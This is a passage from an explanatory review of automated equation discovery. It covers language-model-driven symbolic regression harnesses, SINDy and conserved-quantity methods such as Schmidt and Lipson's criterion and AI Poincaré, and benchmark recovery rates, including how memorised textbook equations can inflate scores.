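4. LLM-SR stores the programs and draws on the high-scoring ones for the next prompt.

For the spring, the model might propose acceleration = −p₀·x − p₁·v − p₂·x³, where x is position and v is velocity. These terms describe an ordinary spring, friction, and a spring that stiffens as it stretches. Genetic programming would have to assemble them from random pieces.

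The language model's first ideas are rarely enough, though. Li and colleagues recorded LLM-SR's progress on LSR-Synth using a small language model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. LLM-SR had solved 3 of the 129 problems after 20 calls to the model and 44 after 1,000, with most of its successes coming after hundreds of attempts. PySR solved about 42 with no language model, in under a hundredth of the time. LSR-Synth is a hard test of LLM-SR because its problems include invented terms, added to make scientific knowledge less useful.

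IdeaSearchFitter, a system by Song, Cai and colleagues, adds a step: one language model writes a rough formula and a short reason for its idea, and a second turns this into a clean expression. The system recovered 71.7% of a set of physics equations at a noise level where AI Feynman recovered 0.8%. However, the equations come from Richard Feynman's well-known lectures, so the language models may have memorized some of them.

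### Agents that examine the data

In LLM-SR, a fixed program controls when to call the language model and how to use its answer. *SR-Scientist* (Xia, Sun and Liu, 2025) gives the model more control. The model has two tools, one that runs any code it writes to analyse the data, and one that fits an equation's constants with BFGS and reports the error. It can use them in any order for up to 25 turns. SR-Scientist then starts a new conversation containing the best equations so far, and repeats this up to 40 times. Restarting keeps each conversation within the length the model can handle.

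Xia and colleagues removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. These are the percentages of LSR-Synth problems solved, again to within 1%, with three different language models:

| | GPT-OSS-120B | Qwen3-Coder-480B | GLM-4.5-Air |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 63.6 | 49.1 | 48.3 |
| No data-analysis tool | 35.7 | 41.1 | 46.5 |
| No memory of earlier equations | 57.4 | 35.7 | 37.2 |
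| Earlier equations chosen at random | 58.1 | 26.4 | 42.0 |

The value of each part depends heavily on the model. GPT-OSS-120B lost 28 points without data analysis, while GLM-4.5-Air lost less than 2. GPT-OSS-120B tended to write code to study the residuals, the differences between an equation's predictions and the data. If these rise and fall regularly over time, for example, the equation probably lacks a periodic term. GLM-4.5-Air and Qwen3-Coder-480B relied more on averages and correlations, and they depended more on seeing their best earlier equations. Qwen3-Coder-480B did worse with a random selection of earlier equations than with none.

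Xia and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, by reinforcement learning. As in DSR, only the best equation from each run counts. The reward is (2 − log₁₀ s)/3, limited to between 0 and 1, where s is that equation's average percentage error. An error of 100% gives a reward of 0, 10% gives 1/3, 1% gives 2/3, and 0.1% gives 1. The training raised the share of problems solved from 32.3% to 40.9%.

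SR-Scientist makes better predictions, but it rarely finds the true equation. Even its best version wrote an equivalent formula for only 7.75% of the problems.

### Improving the harness

The harness is everything around the language model, including its prompts, tools, memory and rules for when to stop. People usually design it by hand. HarnessSR, which Li and colleagues introduced in October 2026, searches for a good harness automatically while leaving the language model unchanged.

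HarnessSR divides the work among roles. A planner chooses the variables and operators that PySR may use, limits how they can combine, and can suggest starting formulas. Other roles analyse the data, diagnose what is wrong with the results, revise the plan, or combine findings from parallel searches. (An LLM-SR-style equation generator can take PySR's place.) The optimisation has three stages, and Li and colleagues measured the share of LSR-Synth problems solved after each:

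| | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Initial harness | 5.4% |
| After improving each role's prompt separately | 27.9% |
| After searching for good combinations of prompts and workflows | 43.4% |
| After a language model studied records of the runs and rewrote the instructions | 65.4% |

The initial harness did far worse than PySR alone, which solved 33%. The settings may have differed in other ways, but a planner can easily make the search worse by ruling out an operator that the equation needs. Among other faults, the last stage checks for restrictions of this kind made without evidence from the data.

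The finished harness needed 23 language-model calls per problem, compared with about 370 for SR-Scientist with the same model. Finding it took 4,728 complete runs on training problems. Those problems came from the set that Xia and colleagues generated for the same scientific scenarios as LSR-Synth, so part of HarnessSR's advantage may come from being tuned on similar equations. Li and colleagues don't test HarnessSR on a different kind of problem.

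SRHarness, a separate system from Tsinghua University, provides general support for such agents without prescribing a search strategy. 机器之心's *清华大学AI4S研究新进展* (2026), a Chinese press report that gives the team's own results, describes three parts. The first is a common set of tools for analysis, fitting and search. The second is a record of each candidate formula with its error, size and origin, which remains after the conversation ends. The third controls when a line of search continues, branches, restarts or stops.

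The team tested these parts on LSR-Transform, a set of rearranged textbook equations, after removing the variables' meanings and the scientific background. Replacing the full set of tools with only a code runner lowered the recovery rate from 79.3% to 67.6%. Showing the agent only its best formula lowered it from 74.5% to 66.7%, and so did restarting too often. The press report doesn't explain why these starting figures differ from each other or from the main result of 73.0%, so the drops are only a rough guide to each part's importance.

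Restoring the names and scientific background to the same problems raised SRHarness's recovery rate from 73.0% to 93.7% and SR-Scientist's from 39.6% to 62.2%. Some of this gain may come from models remembering the equations. Xia and colleagues had left LSR-Transform out of their own tests because they suspected the models already knew its equations, since the error was already very small on nearly half the problems after the first round.

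A stronger language model can make up for much of what a simpler harness lacks. Without names or background, DeepSeek-v4-flash recovered 20.7% of the equations when run in Codex, OpenAI's general-purpose coding agent, and 73.0% in SRHarness. The stronger GPT-5.5 recovered 68.5% in Codex.

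## How are equations of motion and conserved quantities found from trajectories?

The spring equation in the last section gives an acceleration for every position and velocity. A film of a real spring shows a trajectory instead of accelerations. A trajectory is the state of the system at a series of moments. Researchers look for two kinds of law in a trajectory. An equation of motion gives the rate at which each part of the state changes. A conserved quantity is a function of the state that stays constant during the motion, such as the energy of a frictionless spring.

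### SINDy: regression on rates of change

Brunton, Proctor and Kutz (2015), in *Discovering governing equations from data*, introduced SINDy, short for "sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics". The user lists candidate terms such as x, y, x² and xy, and SINDy assumes that each rate of change is a weighted sum of a few of them. The weights are then the only unknowns, so linear regression can replace the search through trees. In matrix form, the problem is

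dX/dt = Θ(X)Ξ

Each row of X is the state at one moment, and dX/dt holds the rates of change. Each column of Θ(X) holds the values of one candidate term at every moment. Each column of Ξ holds the unknown weights for one equation.

Ordinary regression gives nearly every term some weight, because a useless term can always fit a little of the noise. SINDy removes these terms by repeated thresholding:

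1. Estimate the rates of change from the trajectory, if nobody measured them directly.
2. Fit the weights by least squares.
3. Set every weight smaller than a cutoff λ to zero, ignoring its sign.
4. Fit the remaining terms again, and repeat steps 3 and 4 until no more terms drop out.

One of Brunton and colleagues' tests was a damped oscillator:

dx/dt = −0.1x + 2y
dy/dt = −2x − 0.1y

Here x and y swing back and forth while slowly shrinking toward zero, and the two terms with 0.1 are the damping. We can run SINDy by hand with a library of three terms (x, y and xy) and four invented readings that contain small errors:

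| x | y | xy | dx/dt | dy/dt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.93 | −2.11 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −2.12 | −1.87 |
| −1 | 1 | −1 | 2.09 | 1.91 |
| −1 | −1 | 1 | −1.88 | 2.09 |

For these four points, the least-squares weight of a term is simply the average of its column times the rate column. The weight of xy in the first equation is (1.93 + 2.12 − 2.09 − 1.88)/4 = 0.02. The full result is

dx/dt = −0.100x + 2.005y + 0.020xy
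dy/dt = −1.995x − 0.105y − 0.015xy

A cutoff of 0.05 removes xy from both equations and keeps the four correct terms. Fitting again changes nothing here, but it usually changes the remaining coefficients, because candidate terms tend to overlap and the remaining ones then fit part of what the deleted ones did. With a cutoff of 0.2, SINDy would also delete the damping and return an oscillator whose motion never dies out. Brunton and colleagues suggest using held-out data to choose the cutoff, at the point on the accuracy–size front where extra terms stop improving accuracy much.

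The paper's library for this system had 21 terms, covering every product of x and y up to fifth order. SINDy kept the two correct terms in each equation, with weights of −0.1015 and 2.0027 in the first and −1.9990 and −0.0994 in the second. Testing every subset of the 21 terms would have taken about 2.1 million regressions per equation.

SINDy was also tested on the Lorenz system, a simplified model of convection in the atmosphere. The system is chaotic, so tiny differences in the starting state grow until two trajectories no longer match. Each of its three equations had 56 candidate terms. SINDy kept the correct seven in total, with weights within 0.03% of the true values. Even errors that small eventually make predictions of a particular trajectory wrong, but the recovered equations reproduce the overall shape of the motion.

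SINDy can only return terms in its library, but including every conceivable term also causes problems. In another of Brunton and colleagues' systems, z decays as e^(−0.3t), while x² + y² decays as e^(−0.2t) and its square as e^(−0.4t). A combination of x² + y² and its square looks much like z, so regression can't determine which terms belong in the equation. *Ensemble-SINDy* (2022) recommends starting with low-order polynomials and enlarging the library until the model is both short and accurate.

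Brunton and colleagues' hardest test was a simulation of fluid flowing past a cylinder, which leaves a regular train of vortices behind it. Each snapshot has 292,500 numbers, so they compressed it to three coordinates before running SINDy. The resulting equations had no terms above second order, in agreement with the underlying equations of fluid flow. Specialists had needed about 15 years to explain how those equations could produce behaviour that looks third-order. However, one of the three coordinates came from the 2003 paper that provided the explanation, so SINDy's result relied partly on that earlier work. SINDy also needed data from before the vortices became regular. When Brunton and colleagues left that data out, SINDy returned incorrect third-order terms.

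### Working without derivatives

Step 1 is the weak point. If you record a position every 0.01 seconds with an error of up to 0.01, the difference between two neighbouring readings can be off by 0.02. The estimated speed can then be off by 2, which is as large as the rates of change in the oscillator above. Brunton and colleagues' Lorenz test largely avoided this problem because they added noise to the rates of change rather than to the positions.

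Weak-form variants of SINDy avoid differentiating the data. They multiply both sides of the equation by a smooth weighting function w(t), which is zero at the start and end of some time window, and integrate over the window. Integration by parts then moves the derivative from the data to w:

∫ w (dx/dt) dt = −∫ (dw/dt) x dt

The user chose w, so its derivative is known exactly and the right-hand side uses only the recorded positions. The integral averages out much of the noise in those positions. Each choice of window gives one row of the regression, and the thresholding works as before. Noise still enters through the candidate terms, especially products such as xy.

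*A toolkit for data-driven discovery of governing equations in high-noise regimes* (2021) notes that researchers have used the weak form to find models of fluids and plasmas. The weak form also works outside simulations. *Physics-Informed Neural Networks with Unknown Partial Differential Equations* (2025) describes how Schmid and colleagues applied it to laser measurements of vibrating beams.

### Why conserved quantities are harder

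SINDy has a target, since its weighted sum has to match the measured rates of change. A conserved quantity only has to be some function f of the state that stays constant, and both the number 7 and sin²x + cos²x satisfy that perfectly. The function 4.56 + 1/(100 + x²) isn't quite constant, but it varies so little that it would score better than the true law on any noisy dataset. A program that rewards only constancy will find formulas like these.

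Schmidt and Lipson (2009), in *Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data*, required a candidate to predict something as well. If f(x, y) stays constant while x and y change, then any change in f due to x must cancel the change due to y. Calculus turns this into a prediction about the ratio of the two changes:

Δx/Δy ≈ −(∂f/∂y)/(∂f/∂x)

The left side comes from the data and the right side from the candidate. Take the oscillator above without its damping, so that dx/dt = 2y and dy/dt = −2x. At x = 0.6 and y = 0.8, the rates are 1.6 and −1.2, and the measured ratio is −1.33. Five candidates predict the following:

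| Candidate f | Predicted ratio |
|---|---|
| x² + y² | −1.33 |
| (x² + y²)² | −1.33 |
| x + y | −1 |
| 4.56 + 1/(100 + x²) | 0 |
| 7 | 0/0 (no prediction) |

The trivial candidates now fail. The criterion can't distinguish x² + y² from its square, but both are conserved, and a preference for short formulas selects x² + y². The score is the average of −log(1 + the difference between the two ratios) over all the readings. The logarithm limits the effect of readings where Δy is close to zero, which make the ratio enormous.

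### Pendulums and air tracks

Schmidt and Lipson applied this criterion to real equipment from undergraduate physics courses. They used motion-tracking cameras to record one or two carts on springs, sliding on a cushion of air, and also a pendulum and a double pendulum (one pendulum hanging from the end of another). The search itself was genetic programming with addition, subtraction, multiplication, sine and cosine. The paper's supplement, *Supporting Online Material for Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data* (2009), gives approximate run times on 32 processor cores:

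| System | Time to find the law |
|---|---|
| One cart | 10 minutes |
| Pendulum | 15 minutes |
| Two carts | 1–2 hours |
| Double pendulum | 1–2 days |

The choice of variables decided what kind of law the program found. From the pendulum's positions alone, it returned the equation of a circle. With velocities it found energy laws, and with accelerations it found Newton's second law for the single cart and the pendulum. Each run ended with about ten formulas of different sizes, and a person chose among them. For the double pendulum, accuracy jumped sharply at a formula of 32 nodes, which was the correct expression for its energy:

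k₁ω₁² + k₂ω₂² + k₃ω₁ω₂cos(θ₁ − θ₂) − k₄cos θ₁ − k₅cos θ₂

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the angles of the two arms, ω₁ and ω₂ are their angular velocities and the k's are constants.

The choice of trajectories mattered as much as the choice of variables. The program found conservation of angular momentum when it had data only from fast, chaotic motion of the double pendulum. That law is nearly true when the arms move so fast that gravity hardly matters. The program found approximations that hold for small angles when it had data only from slow swings. It found the exact energy formula only when Schmidt and Lipson combined the two kinds of data.

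Schmidt and Lipson also tested whether simple laws help in finding complicated ones. They took terms from the equations for the single pendulum and the two carts, replaced the variables with the double pendulum's, randomised the constants and used the results as starting formulas. This cut the search time from 30–40 hours to 7–8, a factor of about four or five, though they describe it as nearly an order of magnitude.

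### Hillar and Sommer's objection

The criterion above is for two variables, but the double pendulum has four. Hillar and Sommer (2012), in *Comment on the article "Distilling free-form natural laws from experimental data"*, proved that the supplement's version for larger systems gives every formula the same score.

The larger version picks a pair of variables, x and y, and allows for the fact that each changes along with the other. It replaces the partial derivatives with

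δf/δx = ∂f/∂x + (∂f/∂y)(Δy/Δx)
δf/δy = ∂f/∂y + (∂f/∂x)(Δx/Δy)

and compares (δf/δy)/(δf/δx) with the measured Δx/Δy. But multiplying the first line by Δx/Δy gives exactly the second line, so the two ratios agree whatever f is. We can check this with x + y, which failed the earlier test. With a measured ratio of −1.33, δf/δy is 1 − 1.33 = −0.33 and δf/δx is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. Their ratio is −1.33, so this wrong formula gets a perfect score. The supplement works through the double pendulum's energy to show that the criterion recognises it, and Hillar and Sommer point out that any other function would have passed too.

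A search guided by this formula could not have found anything, so Hillar and Sommer suspect that the program used a different one, with plain partial derivatives and a sign that could be plus or minus. They find that with one sign, this version accepts the energy and any function of the energy. With the other, it can find a Lagrangian (kinetic minus potential energy), but only if the kinetic energy is a plain sum of terms like ½mv². The double pendulum's kinetic energy does not have this form because it includes a term containing ω₁ω₂.

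They also dispute the claim that the program worked "without any prior knowledge about physics". In their view, the criterion already contains the physics, because a formula scores well by satisfying a consequence of Hamilton's equations or Newton's second law. This objection is weak for two variables but strong for larger systems. With two variables, calculus alone guarantees that any conserved quantity satisfies the minus-sign criterion. With four, the contributions need only sum to zero for a quantity to be conserved, but the suspected criterion requires one pair to cancel by itself. For the energy of two carts on springs, the contributions from each cart's position and velocity do cancel separately, because of Newton's second law.

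*Science* rejected a version of this critique that Hillar and Sommer submitted as a technical comment. They propose building in the physics openly by scoring each candidate on how well it satisfies Hamilton's equations, which single out one energy function rather than a whole family. On Schmidt and Lipson's oscillator data, this score peaked at 0.5v² + 3x², which has the right form, while the printed criterion was flat. The plain-derivative version also peaked there. The objection therefore shows that the published method can't have produced the results, but not that the results were wrong.

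### AI Poincaré: counting before searching

It would help to know how many conserved quantities a system has before looking for their formulas. Liu and Tegmark (2020), in *AI Poincaré*, found a way to count them from the shape of the trajectory. The undamped oscillator's state is a point in a plane, which has two dimensions. Because x² + y² is conserved, the point can only travel around a circle, which has one. In general, each independent conserved quantity removes a dimension:

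conserved quantities = dimensions of the state − dimensions of the surface that the trajectory fills

A planet moving in a plane has a four-dimensional state (two numbers for position and two for velocity). Because its orbit repeats, its trajectory is a one-dimensional loop, so there must be three conserved quantities: the energy, the angular momentum and the direction in which the ellipse points.

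To measure the dimension of the surface, the program zooms in until the surface looks flat, as a short arc of a circle looks straight. It takes a point on the trajectory, moves the point by a small random amount and uses a trained neural network to pull it back to the surface. After thousands of repetitions, the points have spread out along the surface but hardly at all away from it. The program counts one conserved quantity for each direction that has less than a tenth of the variance it would have if the points were spread equally in all directions. The random step has to be large enough that measurement noise doesn't hide the surface, but small enough that the surface still looks flat.

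Liu and Tegmark then used AI Feynman to search for the formulas. They avoided trivial answers by requiring a formula to equal 1 all along one trajectory and 2 all along another, which no constant can do. Their data came from simulations of five systems:

| System | Conserved quantities | Formulas found |
|---|---|---|
| Mass on a spring | 1 | 1 |
| Planet around a star | 3 | 2 |
| Double pendulum | 1 | for small swings only |
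| Charged particle in a magnetic mirror | 1 | 1 |
| Three bodies under gravity | 6 | 5 |

The program counted the conserved quantities correctly for all five systems, from each of 100 random starting points per system. Finding their formulas was harder. AI Feynman found 10 of the 13, counting the double pendulum's small and large swings separately, and four of those ten were easy because they are plain averages such as (x₁ + x₂ + x₃)/3. It missed the direction of the planet's ellipse, the energy of the three bodies and the energy of the double pendulum at large swings. Schmidt and Lipson's search had found the last of these in real measurements.

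The count can also mislead, because it describes one trajectory rather than the whole system. When Liu and Tegmark released both arms of the double pendulum at about 65°, the motion repeated, so the trajectory shrank to a loop and the count rose from one to three. They present this as a way to discover repeating orbits, but someone with only that recording would look for two extra conservation laws that don't hold when the pendulum starts from another angle.

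*AI Poincaré 2.0* (2022) starts from known differential equations instead of trajectories. It checks that the conserved quantities it finds are independent of each other, so that energy and energy squared don't count as two. In principle, a researcher could use SINDy to find the equations and then pass them to such a program.

### Learning the coordinates first

SINDy succeeds only if someone has measured the right variables, according to *Discovery of Nonlinear Multiscale Systems* (2018). For example, a pendulum's angle obeys a short equation, but a video of the pendulum records the brightness of thousands of pixels, which doesn't. Kepler faced the same problem with the planets' positions in the sky.

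Champion, Lusch and colleagues (2019), in *Data-driven discovery of coordinates and governing equations*, combined SINDy with an autoencoder. This is a pair of neural networks: an encoder compresses the measurements x into a few coordinates z, and a decoder reconstructs x from z. An ordinary autoencoder has no reason to choose coordinates that obey short equations, since its training only rewards good reconstruction. Champion and colleagues therefore trained the autoencoder and the SINDy model together, minimising

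reconstruction error + λ₁(error in dx/dt) + λ₂(error in dz/dt) + λ₃(total size of SINDy's weights)

where λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃ set the importance of each part. The last term pushes the weights toward zero, and thresholding during training removes the small ones. They demonstrated the method on a pendulum, a spiral wave and a high-dimensional dataset that they generated from the Lorenz system. The user still has to choose the library and the number of coordinates.

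Another approach is to find coordinates in which the equations are linear, so that each rate of change is a weighted sum of the coordinates. Samuel Moore, Brian Mann and Boyuan Chen at Duke University used an autoencoder to find a small set of such coordinates from experimental data in *Automated Global Analysis of Experimental Dynamics through Low-Dimensional Linear Embeddings* (December 2025). Linear equations are easy to analyse, but Champion and colleagues argued that they can't capture the full behaviour of many nonlinear systems. Researchers continue to work on both linear and nonlinear models. *Sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics and Koopman operators with Shallow Recurrent Decoder Networks* (2026) also starts from a smaller set of coordinates, because SINDy works poorly with many variables.

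The output of these methods is only partly readable. Champion and colleagues' method returns a short equation for z, and the Duke framework returns a table of weights, but both define z with a neural network that has far too many weights to read. A researcher can learn little about a pendulum from an equation such as dz₁/dt = −0.1z₁ + 2z₂ without knowing what z₁ and z₂ measure. Plotting z₁ against the angle would show if they match, but if z₁ is an unfamiliar mixture of quantities, the researcher needs a second formula for the encoder.

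## How often do systems recover a law that is already known?

Published rates of exact recovery on problems where the law is already known range from 0% to 100%. The rates for PySR alone range from about 5% to 48%, depending on the test.

The older tests did not need to guard against memorized formulas, because none of the programs at the time had been trained on physics texts.

### The Feynman equations

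Udrescu and Tegmark tested AI Feynman on 100 equations from Richard Feynman's physics lectures. It found all 100, while Eureqa found 71. La Cava, Orzechowski and colleagues (2021), in *Contemporary Symbolic Regression Methods and their Relative Performance*, warn against reading much into comparisons with Eureqa because its code is secret, so nobody outside the company that makes it can give it the same amount of computation as its rivals.

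SRBench was a more controlled test, with 130 datasets whose laws were known. The Feynman collection, including some harder equations from other textbooks, supplied 116 of them, and the other 14 came from differential equations for systems such as predator and prey populations. Fourteen programs each had ten attempts at every dataset. Each attempt used one processor core and ended after eight hours or a million formula evaluations. A formula counted as correct if it differed from the true one only by an added constant or a constant factor, so 2a^1.5 and a^1.5 + 3 would both pass as Kepler's law.

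Without noise, AI Feynman recovered 53% of the equations and the next best program, GP-GOMEA, recovered 27%. La Cava and colleagues don't explain why AI Feynman fell so far short of its original 100%, but the tests differed. SRBench used a newer version of the program, limited its running time, and supplied data without simplifying it by dimensional analysis, which is AI Feynman's first step.

They also added random noise to the quantity being predicted. When the noise was 10% of the signal, four programs, including DSR and one based on Eureqa's published algorithms, beat AI Feynman. On the 14 differential-equation datasets, the top ten programs hardly differed at any noise level.

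Operon made the most accurate predictions on SRBench's black-box datasets, but it recovered few of the known laws. Many of its formulas did not match the known law even though their test scores were almost perfect.

### More realistic measurements

Matsubara, Chiba and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Symbolic Regression Datasets and Benchmarks for Scientific Discovery*, found that the Feynman data looked little like physical measurements. Most values were random numbers between 1 and 5, and even the speed of light varied from row to row. Friction (F = μN) and the force on an electric charge (F = qE) produced identical problems, because each was the product of two random numbers from the same range. About a quarter of the problems had at least one such duplicate.

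Data from a narrow range can also make two laws impossible to tell apart. To convert a position for a moving observer, relativity divides the classical formula by √(1 − u²/c²), where u is the observer's speed and c is the speed of light. At 300 kilometres per second, this changes the result by only 0.00005%, so data limited to speeds like that give a program no basis for preferring relativity.

Matsubara and colleagues remade all 120 datasets. They fixed the physical constants at their true values and usually let each variable range over a factor of 100. They then made a second copy of each dataset with one to three irrelevant variables added, since a scientist rarely knows in advance which measurements matter. These are the recovery rates under SRBench's criterion, with the last two columns worked out from the results for each group:

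| | Easy (30) | Medium (40) | Hard (50) | All 120 | All 120, with irrelevant variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PySR | 60% | 30% | 4% | 27% | 7% |
| uDSR | 50% | 17.5% | 4% | 20% | 5% |
| DSR | 46.7% | 10% | 2% | 16% | 3% |
| AI Feynman | 30% | 2.5% | 2% | 9% | 0% |

Some of the extra difficulty is avoidable in practice. One of the remade problems contains the vacuum permittivity, which is 8.854 × 10⁻¹² in standard units, and a physicist would usually choose units that keep such an extreme number out of the data. Irrelevant variables are harder to avoid, and adding them reduced PySR's successes by three quarters.

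High prediction scores can hide this failure. DSR's formulas had an R² above 0.999 on 76.7% of the easy problems with irrelevant variables, but DSR recovered only 10% of the equations. Nearly half of those accurate formulas used an irrelevant variable.

Exact recovery, by contrast, gives no credit for a near miss, so Matsubara and colleagues also measured edit distance. This is the number of nodes you have to insert, delete or rename to turn the returned formula's tree into the true formula's tree, divided by the size of the true tree and capped at 1. If the true formula is b·sin(a) and the program returns b·cos(a), one of four nodes is wrong and the distance is 0.25. Matsubara's team also asked 23 researchers and doctoral students to rate how close various formulas were to the true ones. The ratings had a correlation of −0.42 with edit distance (negative because a smaller distance is better)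 and almost no correlation with R².

Newer programs cope better with irrelevant variables. *MOSAIC-SR* (2026) describes a search guided by a transformer. With irrelevant variables included, it recovered 74.0% of the easy problems, 54.5% of the medium and 31.2% of the hard. Overall, it recovered about half of the 120 problems, compared with 7% for PySR, although the figures come from the program's own developers.

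### Twelve small datasets

All of these tests used generated data. For the 2025 version of SRBench, Aldeia and colleagues added a track of 12 small datasets, most of them real measurements and the rest simulations with 1% to 20% noise. The datasets have from 6 rows (Kepler's planets) to 236 (supernovae). The team ran each of 25 programs 30 times on every dataset.

Only one program, a genetic programming system called ITEA, recovered one of the laws. It found Leavitt's law, which relates the brightness of certain pulsating stars to the logarithm of their period. The table shows some of the formulas that came nearest to the accepted laws in size and accuracy. The variables are standardised, as they were for Kepler's law.

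| Law | Rows | Formula | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leavitt (pulsating stars) | 26 | −0.94·log P | 0.97 |
| Hubble (speeds of galaxies) | 32 | 0.090 + D | 0.86 |
| Newton (gravity) | 30 | 0.34·m₁/(0.83m₂ − 0.09/m₁) + 1.13 | 0.90 |
| Rydberg (light from hydrogen) | 50 | 1.01·exp(0.1·exp(1.73n₁ − 1.31n₂)) − exp(−0.69n₁) | 1.00 |

In Hubble's law, a galaxy's speed is proportional to its distance D, so the program found the right general form. Its formula for gravity leaves out the distance between the two masses and divides by one of the masses instead of multiplying by it. The Rydberg formula uses inverse squares of whole numbers, but the program replaced them with one exponential nested inside another and still got an R² of 1.00. Its formula for Planck's law of thermal radiation also had an R² of 1.00, but it had 24 nodes and the wrong structure.

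Aldeia and colleagues also compared the programs' formulas with the original laws on both size and accuracy. For almost every dataset, no program beat the original on both, and the formulas they found were either larger and more accurate or smaller and less accurate. You would expect this if the original laws are good ones, so it is weak evidence against the programs. Noise lowers even a true law's R², and a larger formula can then score higher by fitting the noise. Stronger evidence is that the 25 programs together recovered only one law, although two of the datasets have no accepted true equation and standardising makes the laws behind several others harder to recover.

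### Transformed and invented equations

*Deliberate Evolution* (2026) points out that researchers designed the older benchmarks for other kinds of program, so a language model's high score on them may partly reflect memorization.

The results for IdeaSearchFitter illustrate the problem. Song and colleagues gave its language models the names and units of the variables, and compared it with three other programs on the 120 Feynman equations:

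| Noise | None | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IdeaSearchFitter | 82.5% | 80.0% | 79.2% | 71.7% |
| PySR | 48.3% | 34.2% | 31.7% | 25.8% |
| AI Feynman | 53.3% | 33.3% | 13.3% | 0.8% |
| Operon | 20.8% | 7.5% | 0% | 0% |

Noise barely affects IdeaSearchFitter's performance. This could be because it searches well with sensible assumptions about physics, or because a model identifies a famous equation from its variables and reproduces it. Noise makes a formula harder to infer but has little effect on whether a model has memorised it, so this result can't distinguish between the two explanations.

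Parshin Shojaee and colleagues, who also created LLM-SR, built the benchmark *LLM-SRBench* (2025) so that remembering known formulas would help less. They first showed that memorization was a real concern by having a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, generate formulas repeatedly without any clever search. On 100 Feynman problems, its errors dropped suddenly and sharply, which would be unlikely if it were discovering the formulas gradually. Its formulas also ended up much closer to the true ones than on the benchmark's new problems.

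The benchmark's 239 problems are divided between the rearranged equations of LSR-Transform and the partly invented ones of LSR-Synth. A rearranged law of gravitation, for example, might give the distance between two masses from the force. The best system in 2025 recovered 31.5% of the equations. This figure probably applies to LSR-Transform alone, because it matches 35 of that set's 111 problems but no whole number of the full 239.

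The 2026 rates for SRHarness and SR-Scientist, which 机器之心 reported, are far higher. Given names and scientific background, SRHarness succeeded on 104 of the 111 problems (93.7%) and SR-Scientist on 69 (62.2%). Without them, the counts fell to 81 and 44. Both systems used the same language model. SR-Scientist's creators didn't test it on this set, so the Tsinghua team behind SRHarness presumably measured its competitor's scores.

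*AutoSR* (2026) reports recovering six out of six equations from the same benchmark, in 6 to 16 minutes each. But its developers selected those six, so the result isn't comparable with a recovery rate for all 111.

### Remembering and inferring

Rewriting an equation only partly prevents a model from relying on memory. A model that remembers the law of gravitation, for example, can solve it for distance with ordinary algebra. Li and colleagues avoided LSR-Transform for this reason.

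Removing the variable names is a better test. Without them, SRHarness solved 23 fewer problems and SR-Scientist solved 25 fewer. We can't attribute the whole drop to memory, because names also carry information that a scientist would legitimately use. Someone who knows that a variable is an angle will try putting it inside a sine, whether or not they have seen the equation before. We also can't assume that systems inferred every law they recovered without names, since a model might notice that x₁x₂/x₃² fits part of the data and recognise the rest of the equation.

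The earlier comparison with Codex is stronger evidence of inference. Codex and SRHarness ran the same language model, so they had access to the same memory, but without names Codex recovered 23 equations and SRHarness recovered 81. Most of that gap must come from how SRHarness analyses the data and searches.

Invented equations are a stricter test, because nobody has published them for a model to memorise. On LSR-Synth, recovery rates are much lower, even for systems that predict well. The table gives Li and colleagues' recovery rates and prediction scores. The prediction scores use the same 1% test as before. For recovery, a language model judged whether each equation matched the true one.

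| | Prediction success | Equation recovered |
|---|---|---|
| uDSR | 25% | 0.5% |
| PySR | 33% | 5.2% |
| HarnessSR | 65% | 10–13% |

HarnessSR's range covers three different language models. SR-Scientist recovered 7–9% in the same comparison.

Memory may not fully explain why language models succeed on textbook equations, because the invented equations are also harder to infer, for programs with and without a language model. PySR, which has no memory of physics, fell from 48% on the original Feynman equations to 5% here. The gap between the two columns also shows that many wrong formulas fit these data to within 1%, so once a search that rewards accuracy finds one, continuing can improve its score only slightly.

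The newest systems may do better. According to 机器之心, SRHarness with a later DeepSeek model reached 95.5% predictive accuracy on LSR-Synth, and 92.4% on data outside the range it was given. It was close to Codex running GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's strongest released model. These scores measure prediction, and the article gives no recovery rate for LSR-Synth.

The recovery rate also depends on how recovery is defined. *Library Reachability in LSR-Synth* (2026) counts a formula as correct if some choice of constants would make it match the true equation everywhere, even if the program fitted the wrong constants, so a formula counted as correct can still predict badly.

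NewtonBench instead alters the laws of physics. A model that outputs the textbook version of an altered law gets the wrong answer, so its errors can show that it used a memorized law.

### Secret formulas

*ERBench*, by Kahlmeyer and colleagues, keeps its answers secret. Its 1,000 test formulas come from a generator that the developers haven't published. Users download the data, run their own programs and send back formulas. Every download shuffles the problems, rows and variables, and the website returns only average scores, so users can't work out the answers by submitting repeatedly.

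The criterion is the same as SRBench's, but it is checked numerically at 1,000 random points. PySR recovered 29% of the formulas, and gplearn, a basic genetic programming system, recovered 5%. DSR, Operon and the transformer E2E recovered none. All the programs ran with default settings, so tuning might have raised some of these rates. The published results don't include any system built around a general language model, such as SRHarness or SR-Scientist.

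Kahlmeyer and colleagues also examined PySR's results on the public Feynman equations. PySR recovered nearly all of those with one to three operators and almost none with more than 13. More noise steadily lowered the recovery rate and more data raised it, but the length of the formula mattered most.

Programs trained only on made-up formulas have a related problem. Kahlmeyer and colleagues gave three such transformers, including E2E, data from y = x². When they shifted the inputs away from the range used in training, the recovery rate fell sharply. The formula was as simple as before, so the transformers had learned to recognise a parabola only over a familiar range of inputs.

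### Which rates can be compared?

| Test | Year | Noise | Best rate | What counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 Feynman equations | 2020 | None | 100% (AI Feynman) | Correct formula, as judged by the program's creators |
| SRBench, La Cava and colleagues | 2021 | None | 53% (AI Feynman) | Correct up to an added constant or constant factor |
| Remade Feynman data, Matsubara and colleagues | 2024 | None | 27% (PySR) | As SRBench |
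| Same, with irrelevant variables | 2024 | None | 7% (PySR) | As SRBench |
| Same, *MOSAIC-SR* | 2026 | None | About 50% | Equivalent formula |
| SRBench's 12 small datasets, Aldeia and colleagues | 2025 | Real, or 1–20% added | 1 law (ITEA) | Match with the accepted law |
| Feynman equations, Song and colleagues | 2025 | 10% | 71.7% (IdeaSearchFitter) | As SRBench, with names and units supplied |
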